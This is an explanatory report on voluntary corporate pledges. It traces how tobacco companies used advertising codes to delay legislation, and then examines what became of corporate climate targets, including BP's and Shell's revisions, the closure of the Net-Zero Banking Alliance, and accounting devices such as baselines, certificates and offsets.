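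The voluntary agreements did not cause all of the 31-year delay between Joseph's announcement and the ban. Nabarro's bill would have required warnings but not banned advertising. By the 1990s the government opposed a ban in principle, so it might well have done nothing even without an agreement. Cairney and colleagues also describe a more favourable reading, in which governments used voluntary agreements as a first step and meant to take stronger measures if the agreements proved too weak. The agreements probably did most to delay legislation in 1971, when the companies' offer gave the government a reason to oppose a bill that had all-party support and was moving forward.

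### A code for the whole world

In the late 1990s, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began work on a treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Cigarette companies saw it as an "unprecedented challenge" to their freedom to do business (quoted in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*). They feared, among other things, that it would encourage stricter laws in country after country.

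Between 1999 and 2001, British American Tobacco (BAT), Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco worked on an alternative to legislation called Project Cerberus. According to *Project Cerberus* (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, 2008), the companies planned a worldwide voluntary code that would be overseen by an independent audit body and would emphasize preventing youth smoking. The British agreements lacked independent oversight, since half of their monitoring committee came from the industry. But the International Tobacco Products Marketing Standards, which the companies announced in September 2001, did not include the audit body.

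BBC News' *Tobacco firms plan advertising limits* (2001) reported that the companies promised to stop advertising on television and radio and to have the standards in place by the end of 2002. Print advertisements could appear only where a company had reason to believe that at least 75 percent of readers were adults. This threshold is much more precise than the American code's "directed primarily", but it would still let a magazine with 4 million readers carry cigarette advertisements if 900,000 of them were under 18.

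WHO's *Member states need to take action against tobacco advertising* (2001) urged governments to legislate rather than rely on the companies' standards. It argued that any advertisement that appeals to a 19-year-old will also appeal to a 17-year-old, and that the companies had no intention of evaluating the results. WHO was defending its own treaty, but Bonnie Herzog of Credit Suisse First Boston, a financial analyst with no such interest, was also sceptical. In a note to investors quoted in Simpson's *New ad code cosmetic*, she thought the standards would improve the companies' image and might help them counter WHO's proposals. The law was already stricter in many countries. She expected the companies to redirect the "modest amount" they spent on the restricted practices into other promotion, such as displays in shops.

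The standards failed as a substitute for the treaty. The British government declined to endorse them because it had already promised a ban, according to Marketing Week's *Government rebuffs tobacco ad standards*, and countries adopted the treaty in 2003 with a recommendation for comprehensive advertising bans. The standards also had problems as a restraint on marketing. The companies had once planned to have an auditor check compliance, but journalists were doing that job. In 2008 a BBC television investigation in Nigeria, Malawi and Mauritius found BAT breaking its own rules through advertising for single cigarettes, which children can more easily afford, and branded music events that did not keep out minors.

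### The same offer in other countries

Savell, Gilmore and Fooks (2014), in *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*, reviewed 48 articles on the industry's efforts to influence marketing rules between 1990 and 2013. They counted each tactic once for each policy it targeted. Promoting a voluntary code was the second most common tactic, with 18 cases to direct lobbying's 23. Seven of the 18 were in Asia, though the count partly reflects which countries researchers chose to study. Savell and colleagues could not tell which tactics had worked, because many articles did not report what happened to the proposed law.

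*The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* (Nakkash and Lee, 2009) describes an industry plan from around 2000 to offer the Lebanese health ministry voluntary concessions and so "put the matter to bed" for many years. The companies already had a code there, which kept advertising out of publications "directed principally toward minors". Lebanon still had no law restricting tobacco advertising in 2009, though political instability had also stalled legislation.

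The former head of Lebanon's advertising association gave another explanation for the companies' restraint: if advertising stopped, new competitors could not take customers from the market leaders. The American companies had benefited from the broadcast ban in a similar way. According to Nakkash and Lee, Philip Morris and BAT then moved into sponsorship and other promotion outside the code.

India shows how hard it is to isolate a code's effect. In 1994 the health ministry drafted a law with an advertising ban, and the industry's new trade body responded by promoting a voluntary code. The trade body rejected a stricter version from the advertising industry's own standards council, which would have banned celebrity endorsements and models with cigarettes in their mouths. Parliament did not pass a law until 2003. But *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s* (Yadav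 and Glantz, 2022) also describes lobbying by tobacco growers and trade unions, several changes of government, and an expert committee that delivered its report nearly five years late. The code gave politicians an alternative to point to, but it was probably not the main cause of the delay.

### Partial bans and complete ones

Voluntary codes almost always restrict some kinds of advertising and leave others alone. Such partial restrictions may not reduce smoking, mainly because companies can move their money to unrestricted advertising, as American cigarette makers did after the broadcast ban. In 1994, while ministers were celebrating lower poster spending, a British MP reported that tobacco companies had admitted spending £8 million on sponsoring televised sport.

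Comparisons between countries support this reasoning. Saffer and Chaloupka studied 22 rich countries from 1970 to 1992 and found that comprehensive advertising bans reduced tobacco consumption, while limited bans had little or no effect. WHO also cited joint research with the World Bank, which found that comprehensive bans and price increases had a measurable and sustained effect.

Sackville's counterexample was Hungary, which banned cigarette advertising and still saw a large increase in smoking. One country's experience cannot show whether bans work, because incomes, prices and enforcement change at the same time. The same problem affects the evidence in favour of bans, though less severely when researchers compare many countries over many years. Countries that ban all advertising may also be the ones where governments raise taxes and people are already giving up smoking. The evidence therefore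 supports a comprehensive ban more strongly than it supports any exact figure for the ban's effect.

E-cigarettes have since reopened the argument over regulation. The tobacco industry's share of the e-cigarette market grew from 20 percent in 2014 to 44 percent in 2019, according to *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation*. Health researchers worry about the products' popularity with young people, and many want tighter rules, while the companies argue that e-cigarettes can save smokers' lives.

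## What became of corporate climate targets: reached, missed, dropped or never mentioned again

Almost a third of the companies with climate targets for 2020 never reported the results, and many others have changed or withdrawn their targets long before the deadline. A climate target usually has a percentage, a baseline and a deadline, so it should be easy to check whether a company met it. The tobacco codes were harder to judge because they only described the kind of advertisement to avoid, and both sides could argue for years about what the rules meant.

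### The targets that fell due in 2020

Jiang and colleagues drew their 1,041 companies from CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), which surveys companies every year about their emissions and goals. They kept a target only if it ended in 2020, ran for more than three years and covered more than 80 percent of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. They left out companies that had stopped answering CDP altogether, and they left out scope 3 emissions, which are harder to measure and compare. The average target was a cut of about 24 percent.

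They then sorted the companies by what each had last told CDP. A company counted as reaching its target if it reported full progress or marked the target as achieved. It counted as missing the target if it was still reporting on it in 2021 and had fallen short. A target counted as having disappeared if the company stopped mentioning it before 2021 without having reached it.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
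|---|---|---|
| Reached | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

These rules are fairly lenient. Many companies had more than one target, and a company that reached one and quietly dropped another counts as a success. The progress figures also came from the companies themselves. Jiang and colleagues checked them against the cuts that companies attributed to real measures, such as saving energy or switching to renewable power, and found smaller cuts at companies that had missed their targets. This gives the progress figures some support, although companies reported those cuts too.

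Some companies whose targets disappeared would have met them. Among those with absolute targets, which promise a cut in total emissions, 63.2 percent would have missed, based on the emissions they reported for 2020. The researchers could not check intensity targets, which promise lower emissions per unit of output, because they lacked the output figures. If the same share held for all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 202 more companies would have missed, bringing the total to 290, or 28 percent of the sample instead of 8.5 percent.

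The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15 percent of them happened in 2020. Companies also don't seem to have missed their targets because they aimed too high, as more ambitious targets were no more likely to fail. Industry mattered more. Energy companies had only two recorded misses, but about 39 percent of them had targets that disappeared, the highest share of any sector. Health care, finance, real estate and information technology, which emit relatively little carbon, had the best records.

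### What it cost to miss

Journalists covered three of the 88 misses: those of FedEx, the food company Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. All three companies had already admitted the miss in their sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies, but only 26 of the reports acknowledged the miss, 16 of them in plain words such as "missed". The twelve companies that issued press releases about their results had all met their targets. The researchers found no news coverage of the targets that disappeared.

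The study found no significant penalty for missing a target when it compared companies that missed with companies that succeeded, before and after the results came out. Share prices did not move significantly in the three days around the news, and shareholders did not file more environmental proposals. The one exception was that the rating agency MSCI gave lower scores to companies that had missed an easy target. Investors did not react significantly when companies announced their targets either, so the rewards for announcing came only from the media and the rating agencies.

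The two missed targets that made headlines may have had consequences for the companies. Around the time of the coverage, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8 percent worse than expected and FedEx's 4.2 percent worse, and both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons. But if the effect is real, the penalty fell on companies that had been honest about missing their targets. Journalists mostly learn of a missed target from the company that missed it, so a company largely controls its own chance of being detected.

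### Fewer successes under stricter rules

In the study, companies in countries that required environmental disclosure reached their targets less often (425 of 750, or 57 percent) than companies in countries that did not (208 of 291, or 71 percent). This result does not fit the view that more regulation makes companies keep their pledges. The difference came mainly from disappeared targets, which made up 34 percent of outcomes where disclosure was mandatory and 22 percent elsewhere. Countries that put a price on carbon also had lower success rates, again because more targets disappeared.

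Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations but test neither. Companies under stricter rules may face more pressure to reach their targets, which makes quietly dropping a target more attractive than publicly missing it. Or companies elsewhere may be reporting successes that closer scrutiny would disprove, in which case their higher success rate is overstated. The comparison also uses simple counts, without adjusting for differences in industry or in the targets themselves, so it can't show that disclosure laws made companies do worse.

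The first explanation seems plausible, because a law can require a company to publish its emissions without requiring it to say what became of an old target. Jiang and colleagues wanted American companies to report their targets and their yearly progress. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024 but promptly suspended it when opponents sued. In May 2026 it signalled that it would rescind the rule.

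Press attention may have more effect. Fewer targets failed or disappeared in countries with a freer press, and companies whose emissions got more news coverage were more likely to reach their targets. But companies with good results may simply attract more coverage.

### Changing the target before the deadline

A company that expects to miss its target can revise it before the deadline. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) examined the published reports of 2,986 American listed companies from 2000 to 2024. Of the companies that had announced a target for cutting emissions, 83 percent revised one before it fell due. About 42 percent of the revisions made the target less ambitious, 15 percent made it more ambitious and 44 percent left the ambition unchanged. The study measured ambition by the size of the cut, not its deadline,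 so some of the weaker targets may have been due sooner.

This suggests that counting results only at the deadline misses many targets that were weakened along the way. A company that lowers its target from 30 percent to 20 percent and then cuts emissions by 20 percent has met the revised target but not the original one. According to Aldy and colleagues, the electric utility Xcel Energy missed a target for 2012 (7 percent less carbon per unit of output than in 2003) and another for 2017 (23 percent lower emissions than in 2005). In 2018 it promised a larger cut of 80 percent by 2030.

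Their database also shows that in 2023, CDP's surveys missed 58 percent of the American companies with public targets, because those companies had announced them only in their own documents. CDP covered a larger share in the early 2010s, when many of the targets for 2020 were new. But the companies Jiang and colleagues studied had higher stock market values and better environmental records than other companies that answered CDP, so a broader sample might well have done worse.

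American companies have also begun to drop targets altogether. The number of companies with climate targets in the database fell 7 percent, from 1,135 in 2023 to 1,056 a year later (Salvador 2026, *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines*).

### BP and Shell

The two big British oil companies revised their targets in public and gave their reasons.

| Date | Company | Old target | New target |
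|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | BP | Oil and gas output down 40% by 2030 | Down 25% by 2030 |
| March 2024 | Shell | Carbon intensity down 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, from 2016 | Down 15–20% by 2030; no target for 2035 |
| February 2025 | BP | Oil and gas output down 25% by 2030 | Output of 2.3–2.5 million barrels a day in 2030 |

In 2020, BP's chief executive, Bernard Looney, pledged to cut the company's oil and gas production by 40 percent by 2030 while expanding renewable energy. BP reduced the planned cut to 25 percent in 2023, while Looney was still in charge, and dropped it under his successor, Murray Auchincloss. BP produced 2.36 million barrels a day in 2024, according to World Energy Data's *BP drops climate targets in pivot back to oil and gas*, and its new target for 2030 is between 3 percent below and 6 percent above that level.

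In *Growing shareholder value* (2025), its strategy announcement, BP said it had retired every aim it first announced in August 2020. It planned to invest about $10 billion a year in oil and gas. It planned to invest $1.5–2 billion a year in what it calls transition businesses, such as biofuels and electric car charging, over $5 billion a year less than it had previously planned. It also set four "primary targets", all financial, that would help to determine pay.

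In the same announcement, BP said it had already cut emissions from its own operations by about 38 percent since 2019, more than the 20 percent it had promised by 2025. It changed its aim for 2030 to a cut of 45–50 percent.

BP kept its pledge on operations but dropped its pledge on output, probably because the two had very different costs. Suppose an oil company promises not to pump a million barrels a day that would cost $40 each to produce (the numbers are invented). At an oil price of $50, it gives up $3.65 billion a year in profit. At $80, it gives up $14.6 billion. The cost of running cleaner refineries and platforms doesn't rise in the same way. A promise to produce less is therefore most expensive to keep when the industry is doing well and shareholders can see the profit they are giving up.

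According to *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target and weakens 2030 goal* (Gabbatiss, 2024), Shell set targets for the carbon intensity of the energy it sells, meaning the emissions per unit of energy. It never promised to cut total emissions from customers' use of its products. Carbon intensity was 79 grams per megajoule in 2016, and the original targets would have lowered it to 63 grams by 2030 and 43 grams by 2035. Shell has since dropped the 2035 target and replaced the 2030 target with a range, the least demanding end of which is about 67 grams. It could reach any of these figures by selling more renewable electricity alongside the same amount of oil and gas.

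By the end of 2023, Shell had cut its carbon intensity by 6.3 percent in seven years. To reach its old target for 2030, it would have had to cut another 13.7 percentage points in the next seven. To reach the bottom of the new range, it needs to cut another 8.7. Shell would probably count that as meeting its target, because its target for 2023 was a cut of 6–8 percent and Shell (2024) counted the 6.3 percent cut as a hit, its third in a row.

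Shell said it weakened its 2030 target because it had decided to pursue "value over volume" in electricity, which meant selling less of it than planned. It dropped its 2035 target, citing "uncertainty in the pace of change in the energy transition". But it kept its goal of net zero by 2050, which is surely more uncertain than anything due in 2035. Unlike the 2035 target, that goal falls due when hardly anyone who runs Shell today will have to answer for the result.

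Shell did keep its target of halving emissions from its own operations between 2016 and 2030, and had cut them by 31 percent by the end of 2023. It also introduced a new ambition to cut emissions from customers' use of its oil products by 15–20 percent between 2021 and 2030. At the same time, it planned to expand its liquefied natural gas business, which the ambition does not cover, by 20–30 percent by 2030.

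### The rise and end of the bankers' alliance

In 2021 a group of banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance under the United Nations Environment Programme. Members promised to bring the emissions tied to their lending and investments to net zero by 2050, and to align their financing with limiting global warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members, which held more than 40 percent of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

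A bank that stops lending to oil companies on its own loses the business without helping the climate, because the companies can borrow from another bank. A shared promise should have helped, since oil companies find it harder to borrow when most large banks hold back together, and no bank loses much business to its rivals. But this only works while most of the large banks stay in, and the alliance had no means of keeping them.

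Banks began leaving the alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the American presidential election on a promise of more oil and gas production, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). The six largest American banks had all left by early January 2025, and Canadian banks followed. In April the alliance loosened its guidance on climate targets, presumably to keep its remaining members. In August its leaders asked members to vote on replacing the membership organisation with a set of guidelines that any bank could use. Members agreed, and on October 3, 2025, the alliance announced that it was closing immediately.

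Some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A joint plan to lend less to oil companies can look like an agreement among competitors to limit what they sell. The cigarette makers had offered to stop advertising on television together only if Congress gave them an antitrust exemption, but the banks had no exemption and, by 2025, little hope of getting one.

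Similar alliances in other parts of finance also closed or suspended their work. The insurers' alliance lost many of its largest members in 2023, after American state officials raised antitrust objections, and closed in 2024. The asset managers' initiative suspended its activities in early 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January (ESG Dive, 2025).

The end of the banking alliance did not cancel any bank's own target, and the alliance's guidance stayed online for banks to use. But a year later, Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) reported that leading banks were scaling back or, in some cases, withdrawing their own commitments.

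### Profits, rivals and politics

BP first weakened its output target in 2023 and Shell revised its targets in March 2024, so Trump's election in November 2024 cannot have caused either change. Both changes came after the energy crisis had raised fossil fuel profits. Shell earned $28 billion in 2023, one of its best years ever. Activist investors were also pressing the British oil companies to concentrate on petroleum, according to Fortune's *Shell waters down its 2030 carbon reduction target* (2024).

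Rivalry probably mattered most for BP. Morningstar's *BP to Slash Green Spending and Lift Oil and Gas Investment* (2025), published on the day of the new strategy, noted that BP's share price had lagged behind Shell's for several years and that investors wanted the gap closed. Auchincloss told them that BP had gone "too far, too fast", as Bacon (2025) reported in *BP ditches climate targets in pivot back to oil and gas*. Shell had promised less, so BP's shareholders could compare the two companies to judge what BP's bolder promise had cost them. It is hard to say how much of BP's retreat was a response to Shell, because both companies face the same oil price and might have changed course at about the same time anyway.

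Shareholders sometimes supported climate plans. In 2021, 89 percent of Shell's shareholder votes supported the strategy that contained the original targets, and shareholders did not revolt when Shell reported on its progress in the next two years. But a shareholder gives up nothing by approving a plan, and can still sell if a rival earns more.

Politics is the more likely cause of the banks' exits. They started in the United States within weeks of the election, and the antitrust allegations gave banks a specific reason to leave. Once the largest American banks had gone, those that stayed had less to gain from the alliance and more business to lose, so competition may have contributed as much as politics to later departures, though the evidence isn't enough to separate the two effects.

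Antitrust threats apply to agreements between companies, not to targets that a company sets alone. If they were an important cause, alliances should have suffered more than individual targets, and so far they have. All three finance alliances closed or suspended their work, while the share of large American companies with a net-zero target slipped only from 52 percent in 2025 to 51 percent in 2026, according to Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026). Shared promises best protect a company from being undercut, but they are also the easiest to attack in court, which is a problem for voluntary pledges in general.

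### The companies' case

Companies say that conditions have changed since they set their climate targets. In *Emission Impossible*, a report for the business research group The Conference Board, Jones (2026) argues that when many companies set their targets, capital was cheaper, governments were doing more about climate change, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. In a poll of executives responsible for sustainability, 55 percent said that cost or competition for capital might lead their company to adjust or delay its targets, 45 percent cited changing rules, and 37 percent cited a lack of suitable technology.

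Jones reasonably argues that a revised target is not always a retreat, since a company may have better data or a different mix of businesses, or a technology it was counting on may be late. But Jones also describes a "strategic retreat", in which a company lowers its ambition or removes a target without a credible replacement. BP's changes to its output target fit that description.

Some of the changed conditions are within the companies' control. Electricity demand is rising partly because technology companies with climate targets are building data centres for AI. Google reported that its electricity demand rose 37 percent in 2025, and Amazon's scope 2 emissions rose 34 percent.

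A lack of government policy is a better excuse. Without a carbon price or regulation, a company may find no buyers willing to pay the extra cost of cleaner steel or fuel. TotalEnergies, the French oil company, said in 2026 that it would not go ahead with a net-zero transition plan because public policies were inadequate. Walmart, the American retailer, said it would probably miss its 2025 target and also pointed to the importance of what governments and others do.

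Aldy and colleagues found that companies' climate promises have tended to follow government policy. Large American companies adopted net-zero targets in much greater numbers soon after the Biden administration set a national goal of net zero by 2050. The Trump administration has since dropped that goal. If companies were mostly following the government, many can now be expected to drop their targets too, though most have not yet done so openly.

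A company can excuse itself in advance by making its pledge depend on government policy. The power company Constellation Energy has promised carbon-free electricity by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements". Shell warns that it may miss its 2050 goal if society as a whole has not reached net zero by then. These conditions are realistic, but they make it almost impossible to say that the company has broken its word. They also turn the pledge into a promise to follow government policy, even though the usual argument for voluntary pledges is that they go further than the law.

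In the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, 58 percent of companies with scope 1 targets reported flat or rising scope 1 emissions between 2021 and 2025. The figure was 62 percent for scope 3 and 40 percent for scope 2, where it was lower partly because companies can buy renewable energy certificates. Not all of these companies will miss their targets, since some have deadlines decades away and may be planning to cut later. But only 24 percent of the executives in Jones's poll were confident about most of their own company's targets.

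### How many targets are left

Most net-zero targets have survived, at least in name. On November 6, 2026, Net Zero Tracker counted 1,246 companies with net-zero targets, or 64 percent of the 1,957 listed companies it covers. That is three times the 417 it counted in 2020, but growth has now stalled. Slightly fewer American companies now have targets, while the share of Chinese companies with one rose from 23 to 28 percent in a year.

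These figures understate the retreat, because a company that drops its 2030 target but keeps its 2050 goal, such as Shell, still counts as having a target. For the first time, Net Zero Tracker also looked at how the 50 largest listed companies had changed their targets, including cases where a company covered fewer of its emissions or began to call a commitment an aspiration. More had weakened or dropped targets than had strengthened them. Most of the weakening had happened since 2024, particularly at oil and gas companies and financial institutions.

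The quality of the remaining targets has improved from a low starting point. Of the companies with net-zero targets, 78 percent now have a plan to meet them, up from 69 percent a year earlier. Because a plan can contain very little detail, Net Zero Tracker also applies seven minimum criteria for a credible target. Only 11 percent of the companies, about 137 out of 1,246, meet all seven, up from 7 percent.

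## How a pledge can be met on paper: baselines, offsets, certificates and changed definitions

Most companies with climate targets for 2020 reported reaching them, but a company can report lower emissions without changing what goes into the air. It can pick a convenient baseline, count emissions per unit of output, leave out its suppliers, sell a dirty plant, or buy certificates and offsets. Most of these methods are legal, and some have good uses. (Antibiotic pledges have the same weakness: a farmer can relabel growth promotion as disease prevention, and a meat company can switch to a label that promises less.)

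Two organisations write most of the rules. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol) tells companies how to count their emissions. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a British charity, checks whether companies' targets are in line with climate science, and more than 11,000 companies have set targets with it. SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0*, published in June 2026, is stricter about some of these methods than the version it will replace, and looser about others. Companies cannot submit targets under it until early 2027.

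### Choosing the baseline

A company that measures its target from an earlier year of high emissions can count cuts it made before announcing the target. If it emitted 120 tonnes in 2015 and 100 in 2025, a pledge to be 25 percent below the 2015 level by 2030 requires it to reach 90 tonnes, only 10 percent below its 2025 level. The American 33/50 programme benefited from an early baseline in the same way.

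Under the new SBTi standard, companies are to use the most recent year with complete data as their baseline and set a new one every five years. They can still advertise a target against an earlier year if the validators confirm that the target is equally ambitious.

The new rule prevents a company from taking credit for old cuts, but one that has just grown fast can measure its target from its new, higher emissions. In 2025 SBTi approved a 2030 target for the clothing company Shein that lets its emissions more than double from their 2021 level, according to the NewClimate Institute, a research group that often criticises corporate targets. The target presumably counts from a later year, when Shein was already much bigger, which the new rule would still allow.

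A company that resets its baseline every five years also doesn't have to make up for the extra tonnes it emits when it falls behind. A straight line from 100 tonnes today to 10 tonnes in 25 years passes through 82 after five years. If the company is still emitting 100 tonnes by then, its new line starts from there, and it has to cut 4.5 tonnes a year instead of 3.6.

### Emissions per unit of output

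A company can meet an intensity target while its total emissions rise, as Péchiney expected to do with its carbon dioxide. Suppose a factory makes 100 units and emits 1 tonne for each, or 100 tonnes in total. If output grows by 50 percent and emissions per unit fall by 30 percent, the factory emits 150 × 0.7 = 105 tonnes. It has beaten a target of cutting emissions per unit by 25 percent, but its total emissions have risen by 5 percent. To keep its total emissions from rising, it would have had to cut emissions per unit by a third.

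A fair argument for intensity targets is that a company that takes customers from dirtier rivals can reduce the world's emissions while its own go up. Even the NewClimate Institute accepts that a target for total emissions may be unfair to such newcomers. But an intensity target rewards all growth in the same way, including growth that takes no customers from dirtier rivals.

SBTi will still allow intensity targets for scope 1, but a company that chooses one must publish a transition plan and promise to bring its scope 1 emissions close to zero by 2050. Targets for the share of clean electricity have a similar flaw, because a company can meet one while using more electricity that isn't clean. If a company doubles its electricity use from 100 to 200 units while the clean share rises from 50 to 70 percent, the rest grows from 50 units to 60. The new standard therefore requires larger companies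 to set a scope 2 emissions target if they expect their electricity use to grow by more than 20 percent a year.

### Leaving out suppliers and customers

About 95 percent of Shein's emissions come from its value chain (scope 3), mostly from the suppliers that make and ship its clothes. A company with that split could halve the emissions from its own operations and cut its total by only 2.5 percent. Jones found that 82 percent of S&P 500 companies disclose scope 3 emissions but only 33 percent have a target for reducing them.

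Under the current SBTi rules, a company needs a scope 3 target only if scope 3 makes up more than 40 percent of its total emissions. The new standard requires one from all large companies and from medium-sized companies in rich countries, but lets them leave out any category that accounts for less than 5 percent of their scope 3 emissions, all employee commuting, and some activities they cannot influence, such as how an unknown customer processes their product. Some can also get an exception for emissions from the use of their products if they show that none of the available kinds of target fits.

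Companies without good data often estimate emissions by multiplying what they spend on a product by an average emissions factor. Under this method, a builder who pays 20 percent more for low-carbon steel would report 20 percent more emissions from steel, while one who negotiates a lower price for ordinary steel would report a cut.

Companies can avoid measuring any reduction in emissions by promising that a growing share of their suppliers will have their own climate targets. At first, they could meet such a pledge before any supplier had cut its emissions. In *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, an analysis for the NewClimate Institute, Hans and Mooldijk (2026) found little evidence on whether these targets work.

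### Selling a plant and buying certificates

A firm can meet a pledge by selling a plant and buying renewable energy certificates, even if total emissions don't fall. For example, a firm emits 60 tonnes from its own plants (scope 1) and 40 tonnes through the electricity it buys (scope 2), and promises to halve its total of 100. It sells a plant that emits 20 tonnes and buys certificates to cover all its electricity, which lets it report zero for scope 2. It now reports 40 tonnes, a cut of 60 percent. But the new owner runs the plant as before and the power stations burn as much fuel, so total emissions are still 100 tonnes.

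The usual way to correct for the sale is to restate the baseline as if the firm had never owned the plant. SBTi will require this when changes add up to 5 percent or more of baseline emissions in any scope, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a large sale into small ones. Here the sale removed a third of scope 1 emissions, so the baseline must be restated from 100 tonnes to 80. The firm still meets its target, because its 40 tonnes are half of the new baseline.

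| Way of counting | Baseline | Now | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the firm first reports it | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| Baseline restated after the sale | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Restated, with electricity at the grid average | 80 | 80 | None |
| What the air receives | 100 | 100 | None |

Separate targets for scope 1 and scope 2 would also show that the firm has not cut emissions from its remaining plants, which emit 40 tonnes, the same as in the restated baseline. The new standard requires separate targets. The current version allows a combined target, and companies can keep using that version to set new targets until January 31, 2028, according to SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*.

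### What energy certificates achieve

A wind farm or other renewable generator receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour it adds to the grid and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. The buyer still draws the same power from the same grid. Under GHG Protocol guidance from 2015, companies report two figures for their scope 2 emissions. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid, and the market-based figure accounts for certificates and contracts.

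The market-based figure makes sense if buying certificates leads developers to build more wind farms. In a 2022 study, Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues argued that it rarely does, because certificates are usually too cheap, and their price too uncertain, to affect investment decisions. A company on a coal-heavy European grid can buy them from a Norwegian dam that has been running for decades.

In a study of 115 companies with SBTi-approved targets, 89 percent had used certificates to claim cuts. Between 2015 and 2019 the companies reported a combined 31 percent reduction in emissions from purchased energy. About two thirds of that reduction came from certificates that probably did not lower emissions, which left a real cut of about 10 percent. SBTi's minimum for a 1.5-degree target was 4.2 percent a year, or about 17 percent over the four years, so the companies appeared far ahead of the required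 pace but were actually behind it. Most of the real cut came from cleaner grids, while the companies' own electricity use went up.

Bjørn and colleagues treated certificates bought through power purchase agreements as likely to lead to new plants. In these agreements, a company agrees to buy electricity and certificates from a particular generator for ten years or more, which can help the generator borrow money to build a plant. For other certificates, they relied on earlier research and did not measure each certificate's effect. If some of those certificates did lead to new wind farms, the real cut was somewhat larger than 10 percent.

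A later study, Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025), *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, tested the effect of stricter rules on 206 companies that had more than doubled their certificate purchases between their baseline, typically 2019, and 2022. It excluded certificates that came from too far away, from old plants, or without a power purchase agreement. The companies' combined cut in scope 2 emissions shrank only from 21 to 17 percent, but the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28 to 50 percent, or by about 45 companies. Many were evidently so close to the line that excluding a few doubtful certificates put them behind. A small group of companies looked better under the stricter rules because they had replaced weak certificates with better ones.

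Newer figures show a similar gap. Jones reports that the median scope 2 emissions of S&P 500 companies fell 59 percent between 2021 and 2025 by the market-based method and 39 percent by the location-based method. Part of the difference may come from power purchase agreements that did add clean electricity.

Brander, who worked on both certificate studies, proposed either dropping certificates from the accounts or counting only those that lead to new generation, according to the University of Edinburgh Business School (2022). SBTi's new standard goes part of the way. Certificates must generally come from a grid that could deliver the power to the buyer, and from a plant built or re-equipped within the past 15 years. This excludes the old Norwegian dam but still allows certificates from a ten-year-old wind farm nearby that would keep running whether or not anyone bought them. Companies can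 also keep using existing long-term contracts that don't meet the new location rule.

### Clean power at the right hour

Certificates usually have to match a company's electricity use over a year, not hour by hour. If a company uses 100 megawatt-hours by day and 100 by night, it can buy 200 certificates from a solar farm and count all its electricity as clean. Hourly matching would count only the daytime half, because the solar farm generates nothing at night, when the grid may be burning gas.

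Drafts of the new SBTi standard would have required large electricity users to phase in hourly matching from 2030. The final version only requires them to publish their hourly percentage, and offers public recognition to companies that meet a threshold. The threshold is 50 percent until 2030, 75 percent until 2035 and 90 percent after that. Watson (2026), SBTi's head of corporate standards, defended this approach in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* as a way to encourage hourly matching without creating near-term barriers to action.

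In October 2025 the GHG Protocol opened a consultation on stricter rules that would require large organisations to match their certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, and all organisations to buy clean power that could plausibly reach them. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries and low support for both ideas. Only 22 percent of all respondents and 12 percent of businesses strongly favoured the hourly rule, according to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*.

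The respondents' arguments deserve more attention than these percentages, which are weak evidence of whether the rule would work, since companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62 percent of the responses and companies would pay much of the cost. Many respondents said that the market-based method is meant to record what a company buys, so it doesn't need a physical link to the power the company uses. Others feared that the cost and paperwork would lead companies to cut their clean energy purchases. Large buyers made a similar argument in a letter, according to *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric warn GHG Protocol*.

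If most certificates achieve little, losing some of the demand for them would do little harm. Losing power purchase agreements would matter much more. Supporters of the rule think it would steer money towards new plants and towards storage for the hours when clean power is scarce. Gavin McCormick of the non-profit WattTime told Trellis that a third option was to reward whatever cuts emissions most cheaply. A company might then get credit for paying for a solar farm on a coal-heavy grid where it has no operations. This would probably do more for the climate per dollar, but it depends on estimating what would have happened otherwise, which has caused problems for offsets.

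In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked its working group to develop several approaches instead of one. Nellissery and Todea do not expect the next consultation before the second quarter of 2027 (*GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, 2026). The 2015 guidance stays in force until the revision is finished.

### Offsets

An offset is a credit for emissions that someone is said to have avoided or removed elsewhere. Offsets are hard to check, as forest credits show. The developer of a project forecasts how much forest would disappear without it and sells credits for the difference between the forecast and the actual loss, so a higher forecast earns the developer more. If the forecast is 1,000 hectares and 600 disappear, the developer sells credits for 400. But if similar forests nearby show that only 650 hectares would have disappeared anyway, the project saved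 50 hectares, and seven out of every eight credits represent no forest saved.

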